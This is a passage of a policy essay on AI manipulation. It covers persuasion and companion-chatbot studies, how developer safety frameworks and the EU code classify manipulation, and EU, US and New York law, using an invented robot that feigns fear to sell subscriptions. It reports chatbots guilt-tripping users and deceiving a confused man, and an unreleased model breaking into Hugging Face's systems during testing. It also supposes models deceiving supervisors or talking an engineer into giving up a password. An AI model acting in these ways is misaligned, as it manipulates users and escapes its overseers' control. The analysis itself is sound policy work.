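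In a newer case, parents in North Carolina sued Google in November 2026 over an AI assistant that their 13-year-old daughter used at school, according to *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026). They alleged that the assistant had triggered a mental health crisis in their daughter, who had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with it. No court has tested these allegations.

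Even if every allegation were true, not all of the cases would involve manipulation. A chatbot may fail a suicidal child by responding badly to a crisis, without any attempt to steer the child or prolong the conversation. Telling a confused man that a fictional woman is waiting for him is a clearer case of manipulation, because the false statement gave him a reason to go to meet her.

### Persuasion on other subjects

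The replies to goodbyes show that a companion can hold people's attention, but they don't show whether an attached user is also easier to persuade, which a political campaign or a seller would want to know. There is good reason to suspect so, since people often take advice from friends that they would ignore from a stranger. The UK AI Security Institute appears to take the possibility seriously. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), by Gausen, a researcher there, treats relationship-seeking as one of three capabilities through which AI influences people, alongside persuasion and deception.

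The published evidence on whether attachment makes people easier to persuade is indirect. In a study by Velez and colleagues, participants spent four weeks getting used to an AI assistant before it began eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income. During those first four weeks, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The covert arguments still had almost no effect, and there was no sign in the weekly surveys that the effect was growing. Familiarity did not make participants easy to persuade, but the arguments seldom came up, and a small rise in trust in a work assistant is very different from emotional attachment.

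The same project also shows that a familiar assistant can change minds when the subject does come up. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly either favourable to social media or balanced. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Nobody discussed social media with an unfamiliar assistant for comparison, so familiarity may have contributed nothing.

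De Freitas and colleagues found that their most effective reply kept people chatting just as long after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. That reply relies on curiosity, which doesn't require a relationship. Guilt might well require one, and it had no measurable role in their experiments, perhaps because people feel they owe little to a chatbot they have just met.

People will also follow advice from a chatbot they aren't attached to. *Tailored to you* cites research in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. Attached users might be less demanding about the reasons, and if so, attachment would increase compliance with bad advice more than with good advice.

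In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had spent a month with a relationship-seeking model were more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. This is a hint that a relationship with an AI can change beliefs about more than the relationship itself. But the belief is still about AI, so it may reflect what people had experienced, and the result does not show that they would accept the model's word about politics or money.

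Kirk and colleagues also gathered data for a much more direct test. Every week, their participants discussed moral dilemmas with the model and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because they randomly assigned how friendly each model was, the researchers can check whether a month of relationship-seeking made people more willing to change their moral judgment or part with their money. They reserved these results for a separate paper, which did not appear in searches in late 2026.

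## The case for and against a separate harm category

Developers and regulators have had to classify manipulation before anyone knows how much a face, a body or a month-long friendship with the user adds to a model's influence. The classification matters because a developer whose safety framework gives a risk its own category must have new models tested for it, set a threshold for how much ability is too much, and commit in advance to what it will do when a model reaches that threshold. Without a category, the company's researchers may still study the risk, but their findings don't oblige the company to delay a release.

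### What a category does in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. A group of senior safety staff reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

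Applying the cybersecurity category took substantial time and computing in 2026. In August, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which added roughly 20 per cent in extra computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

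If Astra had instead been exceptionally good at manipulating people, the same framework would not have required OpenAI to test for it or do anything about it.

### How the frameworks differ

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI used to rate each model low, medium, high or critical for persuasion, as it did for cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the old definition of critical as the ability to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. High meant, roughly, the ability to change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI had promised not to release a model that posed more than a medium risk, and it rated GPT-4o and its later model o1 medium for persuasion.

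In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace it: the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such records can expose a fake photograph, but they do little to protect someone who is persuaded by what they know is a chatbot.

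The update divided specialists. Fortune (2025) reported that several praised OpenAI for publishing it and for defining risks more clearly, while others were concerned.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests for this ability, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, if this could reasonably be expected to cause extra harm "at severe scale". Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold, Google has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its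 safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and an internal body has to approve it.

Google's manipulation threshold is in the part of its framework on misuse, which covers people who use a model to do harm, so it doesn't obviously apply to a companion app whose own design makes users feel guilty for leaving. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for significant harm that falls short of severe, but only for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models. Google also labels the manipulation threshold exploratory.

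Another clause allows Google to consider, when deciding whether a release is acceptable, what other public models can do and how well their makers have protected them. If a rival has already released an equally manipulative model with few safeguards, Google can count the added risk of its own model as low. Google's new category could therefore have less effect because OpenAI dropped its own.

European rules have since brought manipulation back into other companies' documents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this chapter gives the makers of the most advanced models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four risks signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The code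 describes manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, by means such as deception and personalised targeting.

Anthropic includes manipulation in one of its two frameworks. The latest version of its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Anthropic (2026) explains that the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to satisfy California's AI safety law and other rules, also covers harmful manipulation and sorts models into tiers.

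OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The other three have tables of risk tiers with examples. Manipulation has a paragraph instead, in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing before it. Its examples are political, such as influence operations and election interference. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company began rewriting that framework in August 2026, but searches in early December found no new version.

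| Document | Status of manipulation in December 2026 | What follows for a highly manipulative model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not included | Nothing under this framework |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Included as exploratory, without tiers | Mainly monitoring after release |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Included, with an exploratory threshold | A safety case and approval before release |
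| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Included, with tiers | Assessment and safeguards according to tier |
| EU code of practice | One of four named risks | Signatories have to assess the risk and keep it acceptable |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Discussed under malicious use, with human autonomy treated separately | Nothing directly, since the report only informs governments |

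Of the three companies, only Google has a manipulation threshold in the framework that sets out its own view of severe risk. OpenAI and Anthropic include manipulation in documents they wrote to comply with the law, so regulation probably did more than agreement among developers to establish the category. The code also does not reach every developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) compared eight companies and named frameworks for all but three, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

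### OpenAI's criteria applied to manipulation

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not meet the criteria, but it did not go through the criteria one by one.

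To be plausible, a risk needs a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm, and one is easy to construct for manipulation. Suppose a health assistant with 100 million users persuades 1 per cent of them to refuse a treatment that would have cut their risk of death by half a percentage point. About 5,000 more people would die. Nobody has shown a model doing this, but the criterion requires only a possible path.

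The case for a separate category is weaker on measurement. OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, but manipulation experiments have measured effects on small donations, petitions and opinions about invented products. Tests in other categories are also indirect. OpenAI checks whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a biological weapon, but nobody tests whether a novice could actually make one. Manipulation researchers can at least observe a model influencing real people, but they can't yet say how an effect on a $3 bonus relates to one on someone's savings.

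The result for severity depends mostly on which harms OpenAI chose to count. Its definition covers deaths, injuries and financial losses, so an election decided by manipulation would count only if violence or an economic crisis followed. The loss of people's control over their own decisions would not count, however many people it affected. The definition in OpenAI's governance framework is easier to meet, because it includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. But manipulation may cause harm through millions of separate conversations, none of which looks like an incident.

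OpenAI counts a harm as "net new" if nobody could have caused it with the tools available in 2021, or if its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could cause it is new. Propagandists and confidence tricksters manipulated people without AI, so manipulation seems to qualify only on the second ground. Conversations in the largest political experiment lasted nine minutes on average. Giving 10 million voters a conversation of that length would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 people working full time for a year. A government or a rich campaign could already have hired that many people, so the new danger is greatest from small groups, such as a handful of activists, that could not.

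Mowshowitz suspects that the fifth criterion explains the removal, because it was the only technical ground for exclusion he could find. Most manipulation doesn't take effect immediately, and it can be corrected. The experiments partly support OpenAI, since most of the change in political opinion from a single conversation disappeared within five to ten months. But people can act on a belief before it fades, and someone who changes their vote in the week of an election or sends their savings to a stranger can't take the decision back later.

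Mowshowitz's more radical objection is that persuasion can stop people from correcting the harm it causes. People normally correct a harm by noticing it and deciding to act, but they won't if a model has persuaded them that nothing is wrong. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its testers that it was not especially persuasive. This argument depends on an ability far beyond anything in the experiments, where models moved average opinion by about ten points and many people's opinions did not move at all. But OpenAI wrote its framework to prepare for abilities that models do not yet have, so models' current limits are a weak reason to leave persuasion out.

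Manipulation therefore meets the criteria of plausibility and novelty, arguably fails on measurement, and meets or fails the other two depending on how one reads them. This makes OpenAI's decision not to track it defensible, but its decision not to keep it under study is much harder to defend. The 2025 framework also has "research categories" for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to work out how these abilities might lead to harm, develop better tests for them and publish summaries where it can. Nuclear weapons are on this list, even though OpenAI says it cannot fully study them without classified information. Persuasion needed this kind of work, and Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI did not make it a research category either.

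Parts of the old category remain under other names. The research category on undermining safeguards includes deception, so OpenAI still studies whether a model could deceive the people who supervise it. The one on long-range autonomy includes "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving access or information, for example during a cyber attack. The framework has no equivalent for a model that manipulates an ordinary user about their health, money or vote.

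### Arguments for a separate category

Some supporters argue from process harm, the idea that manipulating someone wrongs them even when no damage follows. If so, rules about damage will always miss part of the wrong. In many countries, a surgeon who operates on a competent adult without consent already commits a legal wrong, even if the patient recovers completely, because the patient had the right to decide. A person who buys a good warranty after a robot has made them less cautious has a similar complaint, though a much smaller one.

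Critics can accept this argument and still doubt that it belongs in a safety framework. Google's threshold applies only when a model could cause severe harm. A clumsy model that frightens or shames users without persuading them would fall far below that threshold, even though it would cause process harm in every such conversation. The argument is therefore a good reason to limit how often a product uses manipulative tactics, but it doesn't support a threshold based on how well a model could manipulate if asked.

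A better argument for a threshold is that small effects can add up across many people. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election and one candidate is ahead by 100,000 votes. Three million of the voters discuss the election with the same chatbot, which leads 2 per cent of them to switch to the other candidate. Those 60,000 switches change the gap by 120,000 votes, which is enough to reverse the result. The other 98 per cent would have voted as they intended, and few of those who switched would suspect that they had been manipulated.

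Campaigns have always tried to do this, and rival efforts tend to cancel out. The field experiment on covert persuasion also found almost no effect, partly because people rarely discuss politics with an assistant. These are good reasons to think the example exaggerates the present danger to elections, but they apply less well to advice on health or money, which people do ask assistants for. Influences also cancel out only if they differ. Human advisers have different prejudices, some of which offset one another, but conversations with one model may all lean the same way.

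Small effects are also hard for outsiders to find. By a rough calculation, a researcher would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to reliably detect that a chatbot had raised support for something from 50 to 51 per cent. The DeepMind study had 10,101 participants in total. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run the comparison, but unless a rule requires it, the company has little reason to look for a result that would embarrass it. An unscrupulous company could also use the experiment to learn which version of its product manipulates people best, so a duty to test would need to include some duty to disclose.

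Supporters of a separate category add that no other category covers these harms. This is true of only some cases, as the invented examples below show.

| Case | Nearest existing category | What that category misses |
|---|---|---|
| A sales chatbot falsely claims that a warranty covers floods | Fraud | Very little |
| A robot tells customers only the truth, but its maker chose its face to make them less careful | Fraud | The robot made no false statement |
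| A companion app keeps an adult talking by hinting at a secret | Child safety | The user is an adult |
| An assistant slants its answers on housing policy all year | Election rules | There is no candidate and no campaign |
| A model talks an engineer into giving it a password | Cybersecurity or loss of control | Very little |

The three cases in the middle of the table involve influence but no child, election or obvious lie. They are also the mildest. Even the most effective reply in the experiment on goodbyes delayed people by little more than a minute. An opponent of a separate category could reasonably say that a gap between existing categories matters only if serious harms fall into it. The response would have to be that small losses add up to a more substantial one when a user spends an extra minute or two every night for years on an app they would rather leave. No experiment has followed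 users for long enough to show whether this happens.

### Arguments against a separate category

Opponents point out that people disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends. The same robot can count as manipulative under one philosopher's definition and not under another's, and experts and laypeople have often disagreed about hard cases. A developer who used a vague category might suppress useful persuasion. For example, a chatbot that helps millions of smokers quit changes beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, so a test of persuasive power alone would class it with a very effective propagandist.

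Other harm categories work despite their vague boundaries. Security researchers and criminals look for the same flaws in software, and much of the biology used to make vaccines could also help make weapons. Developers track both areas anyway and work out difficult cases as they arise. Google handles the case of the smokers by requiring that the change in behaviour lead to severe harm.

The drawback of this solution is that once the threshold depends on harm, it hardly matters whether the model bypassed people's judgment. A model that led thousands of people to dangerous decisions through honest but mistaken arguments would be as worrying as one that did it through fear, and Google's main measure of success in its experiments counts both. Google's category is closer to one for harmful persuasion on a large scale. That is reasonable to track, but it gives no special weight to bypassing people's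 judgment, which is what makes manipulation objectionable in itself.

Weak measurement is a more practical problem. Setting a threshold requires a number or at least a clear finding, but existing tests give conflicting results. Counting a model's manipulative tactics can lead to a different conclusion from measuring its effect on opinion, and a model that ranks high on one task may rank low on another. A company could choose a favourable test in good faith, pass it and announce that its model was safe.

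OpenAI concludes that monitoring after release is more useful than testing before it. This makes sense for influence operations, because a single fake comment looks like any other. Investigators usually find an operation by noticing that many accounts behave alike, which they can only do once people are using the model. Monitoring works badly for an assistant that slightly misleads everyone, because there is no unusual account to find. Relying on it also means that members of the public are the first to encounter a manipulative model.

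Supporters reply that good measurement tends to come after a category is created, because someone then has the job of developing it. Google's history only partly fits this, since its researchers had worked on manipulation before the company added the threshold. Flynn and colleagues presented the addition as a way of putting that research into practice. Still, a company that has to report on a risk with every major release has a continuing reason to improve its tests. A research category would provide much of that benefit without implying that the tests are already good enough to decide whether a model should be released.

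Opponents also argue that existing rules already cover the serious harms. Fraud is illegal, many countries regulate campaigning, and child-safety rules apply to chatbots as they do to other products. A separate category might duplicate this work or lead two teams to each assume that the other was responsible. Europe has also banned some manipulative AI, so one could argue that the law already prohibits what it needs to.

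The argument that manipulation needs no category of its own because other rules already cover its harms would also rule out a category for cyber attacks. Theft, blackmail and sabotage were crimes long before AI, but developers still see a point in testing whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems. Laws mostly apply after the damage, to whoever caused it, while developers can use a safety framework to assess the shared ability behind many crimes before anyone has used it. A romance scammer, a propagandist and a dishonest financial adviser could all use the same conversational skill, and if each is covered only by separate rules, nobody is responsible for measuring that skill.

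A developer can train a model to refuse to help with cyber attacks and still sell an excellent programming assistant, but it can't remove a model's ability to persuade without damaging its ability to explain. In political conversations, for example, the instruction to use facts and evidence was among the most persuasive. Requiring safeguards against persuasion might therefore do more damage to a model's usefulness than requiring safeguards against cyber attacks, and achieve less. Google avoids some of this difficulty by relying on measures that leave the ability in place, such as checking who users are, monitoring what they do and closing the accounts of those who misuse the model. These measures can stop a propagandist, but not a shop that is allowed to use the model to sell warranties and uses it to frighten customers.

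These arguments make a stronger case for requiring companies to test for manipulation than for setting a fixed line at which they must stop. Only large developers can detect small effects across many users, and no other rule requires them to look. But companies can't yet measure when a model has become too manipulative to release. The arguments from process harm instead support a standard for how products treat users, which would apply to weak models as well as strong ones.

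### Where manipulation by robots belongs

Every framework described so far classifies risks by what a model can do, and none has a threshold for what happens when a company puts the model into a body. A test of the language model would therefore miss the warranty robot's manipulation, which comes from its face rather than its words.

One option is to treat manipulation by robots and avatars as a separate category of harm. If touch, closeness and the other things a body makes possible produced a distinct kind of harm, that harm would deserve its own specialists and tests.

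The available evidence does not show a distinct kind of harm. Experiments on physical presence gave mixed results for compliance, and none compared the same modern language model in a robot and in a text window. A false promise wrongs a customer in the same way whether they read it or hear it from a robot. A separate category would also need a boundary. A humanoid robot would fall inside it, but it is not clear whether a talking teddy bear, a cartoon on a tablet or a warm voice on the telephone should.

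*Embodied AI*, a 2025 paper by Jared Perlo and colleagues, also has no separate category for manipulation. It divides the risks from AI systems that act in the physical world into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and manipulation by a robot could belong to any of the four. A robot might lead someone towards a dangerous exit, coax them into revealing a secret, sell them something useless or make them dependent on its company. In a scheme that sorts risks by the damage they do, manipulation is one way of causing that damage. That suits outcome harm well, but it leaves no obvious place for the process harm of manipulating a customer who loses nothing.

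Another option is to keep one category for manipulation and treat a body as something that can make it more severe. Criminal law similarly punishes a robbery more heavily if the robber carried a weapon. Existing frameworks could accommodate this with little change. Google already tries to test its models with the kinds of additions that people are likely to build around them, which could include a voice, a face or a robot. OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in how people can use it, and gives significant new features as an example. If OpenAI tracked manipulation, moving a model from an app to a household robot could count as such a change.

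A body may not always make manipulation worse, since robots can also be slow and distracting, and humanlike features raised trust more reliably than they changed decisions. A rule that treated every humanlike product as high-risk would burden harmless ones and might miss a plain-looking smart speaker that can detect when its owner is tired. A body should count as an aggravating factor where tests show that it increases compliance, or where the robot's situation raises the stakes. For example, the stakes are higher when a robot lives with a person who has dementia, even if it is no more persuasive than an app.

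The third possibility is to leave the matter to product safety rules, so that the seller of the finished robot has to show that it is safe. This puts responsibility on the company that knows the most about the product. The developer of a language model may not know that a customer will install it in a teddy bear, while the toy's maker chooses the voice, the face and the age of the intended user. Product safety also has a remedy suited to physical goods, because a maker can withdraw them from sale, as FoloToy briefly did with its talking bear.

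Safety rules for machines have traditionally dealt with physical injuries such as crushed fingers and electric shocks. A robot that talks its owner into an unnecessary purchase causes no such injury. Perlo and colleagues argue that policies written for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not cover the full range of risks from newer machines. A manufacturer could comply with every rule on moving parts without checking how its robot affects a lonely person's judgment. Small manufacturers would struggle to run the experiments needed to check this, because detecting even a large effect on people's compliance takes dozens of participants, and detecting a modest one takes hundreds.

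Treating the body as an aggravating factor is compatible with making the manufacturer responsible, and the two approaches work better together than alone. The model's developer could measure how manipulative the model is in text and share the results with companies that build on it. The manufacturer would then have to test only what it had added, by comparing the finished robot with the same model in a plain text window. For the warranty robot, the manufacturer would offer the same warranty to one group of customers through the robot and to another through text, and record how many questions they ask and how many buy. If the robot's customers ask fewer questions and buy more, the manufacturer has found an effect that testing the language model alone could not have revealed.

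## What the law prohibits and requires

Whether a manufacturer can legally sell a robot that makes customers less careful depends on where the customers live. The European Union bans harmful manipulation by AI in general, California and New York regulate companion chatbots, and China regulates AI services that imitate a human personality. Older consumer and data protection laws also apply.

An invented case helps compare these laws. A woman owns a home robot that talks with her every evening. When she reaches for its off switch, it tells her it is afraid of the dark and begs her to leave it on. When she hesitates, it offers her a "night mode" for $10 a month so that it will never be afraid again. The maker has no reason to think the robot feels fear, and kept these lines because they sold subscriptions.

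### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits several uses of AI, two of which concern manipulation. Point (a) covers manipulation of anyone, and point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

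The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, divide point (a) into four conditions, all of which must be met for the ban to apply. Somebody must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour, or aim to. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

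The home robot's maker meets the first condition by selling the robot. The Act does not define the three techniques, so the Commission defined them. A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, for example through images too brief to notice. A manipulative technique is meant to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias or a weakness. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. The robot's plea is arguably both manipulative and deceptive, because the robot plays on the owner's sympathy and claims to be afraid when it probably is not.

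These definitions settle two of the philosophers' disputes for legal purposes. Manipulation does not have to be hidden, since the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, which could include a guilt trip. It also does not have to be intentional. The ban can apply even if a chatbot learned manipulative tactics from its training data, or because people's ratings rewarded them. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

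Material distortion means that the technique substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally consider the likely effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they may consider one individual if the system tailors its approach to that person. They have to show only that a change in behaviour was likely, not that it happened. Some pleas would probably still be too weak to count, such as the claims of need that delayed people by less than half a minute in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

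The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators decide whether it is significant by considering how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A subscription of $10 a month would not normally count as significant harm. The robot's maker would break the ban only if something worse was likely, such as an owner running up debts on upgrades or losing sleep for months because she could not bring herself to switch the robot off.

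### Why the harm condition leaves a gap

The Commission justifies the ban as a protection of dignity and autonomy, which manipulation can injure even if it causes no other harm. But because the ban depends on significant harm, it leaves most process harm uncovered. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. On the hidden-influence account, this would clearly be manipulation, since the chatbot influences users without their awareness. Article 5 does not apply, however, because any discomfort is temporary and the users' health improves.

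A failed attempt can still meet the condition, since harm only has to be likely. Small harms can also add up, but mainly when they happen to the same person. The European Commission accepts that brief and reversible effects may become significant if they occur often. It also considers the number of victims relevant, but wants the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. A maker that used manipulation to take $10 a month from each of a million owners could therefore escape the ban, despite taking $10 million a month in total.

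A reasonable argument for the harm condition is that advertisers constantly appeal to emotion, and without the condition, such large fines could make companies afraid to use AI for ordinary marketing. The Commission tells regulators to interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are so high. This is a good reason not to apply the largest fines to trivial manipulation, but it does not show that it should be legal.

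Critics also doubt that the ban will work against companion apps. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, argues that the harm condition often excludes psychological damage. The guidelines do cover such damage, and give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. But the Commission concedes that psychological harm is hard to measure, so the practical difficulty is proving it. Even in their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues detected no such harm from friendlier models on average.

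Point (b) gives more protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Regulators do not have to show that the technique impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, but significant harm must still be likely. The Commission says harm that adults might tolerate can be unacceptable for children. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under point (b), because anyone may experience it. A lonely adult therefore has to rely on point (a), even though loneliness may be what makes the robot's plea effective.

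In 2026 the EU amended Article 5 but left its rules on manipulation unchanged. Two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover apps that create intimate images of identifiable people, and AI-generated child abuse material, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Since 2 August, companies have also had to make sure that people know when they are talking to AI, but a robot's owner already knows this, so the requirement gives them no new information.

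### Consumer and data protection law

EU consumer law fills part of the gap because it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading or aggressive sales practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. The European Commission notes that even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. This could be relevant to the warranty robot, which tells customers only the truth.

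The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair. One is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they do not buy. The home robot pleads for itself rather than for a salesperson, so this item does not strictly apply, but it shows that lawmakers have already banned one appeal to pity without requiring proof of harm. Another item bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something. If the owner is an adult, a regulator could argue that the plea is misleading, because the robot's fear is invented, and that it was likely to sell subscriptions.

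Consumer law, however, applies only to commercial dealings, so it would not cover a robot that pleaded with its owner to vote for a particular party. BEUC also considers the directive outdated for digital products, and enforcement is divided among national authorities.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could add designs to a new blacklist and, for some violations that affect several countries, could itself impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The definition of a vulnerable consumer would also include people whose judgment is impaired by a grave misfortune, which might cover someone recently bereaved. The European Parliament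 and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving any consumer product, including a robot. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and for a design that they said encouraged emotional dependence. The FTC does not have to act on such complaints. That September it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children, but it did not accuse them of breaking the law.

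Under US law, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC explained that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but that emotional distress alone is ordinarily not enough. The FTC could therefore add together the payments of a million robot owners but give little weight to the guilt that made them pay. The EU's guidelines on Article 5 seem not to allow payments to be added together in this way. The maker would probably answer that owners could easily have refused to pay. The FTC might have a better case for deception if reasonable owners paid because they believed the robot was afraid.

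Data protection authorities can act without proving manipulation. BEUC reports that in May 2025 Italy's authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did too little to check users' ages. Luka could in principle have corrected all three faults without changing how its chatbot talked to people, so the fine sets no precedent for treating manipulation as a wrong, though it is evidence that regulators can penalise a companion app quickly.

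### Rules for companion chatbots

New York was the first US state to regulate companion chatbots, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*. Its 2025 law requires operators to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human, and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

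California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI systems that converse in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and must report annually from July 2027. For users they know to be minors, they must issue break reminders at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation.

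None of these duties prevents a chatbot from claiming to be lonely or frightened. The home robot could plead with its owner every evening and still comply with SB 243, as long as nobody would mistake it for a human.

New York's second law is much stricter. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) sets out features that operators may not offer to minors. These include features through which a chatbot would:

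- suggest that it is human or alive, or that it has human emotions
- imply that it has a personal relationship with the user
- make emotional appeals or give personal opinions
- flatter the user
- ask about the user's emotions without a prompt
- use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
- encourage the user to keep their conversations secret

The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and does not have to show that a feature influenced or harmed anyone. The law therefore covers process harm to minors far more fully than Article 5 does. If the home robot's owner were 12 years old, the robot's claim to be afraid and its emotional appeal would each be a forbidden feature, even if the child switched it off without hesitating.

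Adults lose this protection once the operator has checked their age. Until then, the operator must give them the restricted version, because it may offer the forbidden features only after establishing that a user is not a minor. If the woman in the example proved that she is an adult, her robot could legally plead with her.

The law also exempts systems that can only provide customer service or information about a company's products. This exemption could cover the warranty robot if it only told customers about warranties. The exemption makes sense for a law about companionship, but it leaves out one of the settings where a company has the clearest motive to manipulate people.

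The EU had no specific rules for AI companions in May 2026, when Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the subject for the European Parliament. In September the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would apply to companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, writes that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, chatbots could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

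The safety exception addresses a problem that remains under New York's rule on personal information, which has no such exception. Suppose a girl tells her chatbot on Monday night that she wants to die. The chatbot should refer her to a crisis service then, but if it cannot use that information on Tuesday evening, it may treat a vague remark from her as harmless.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

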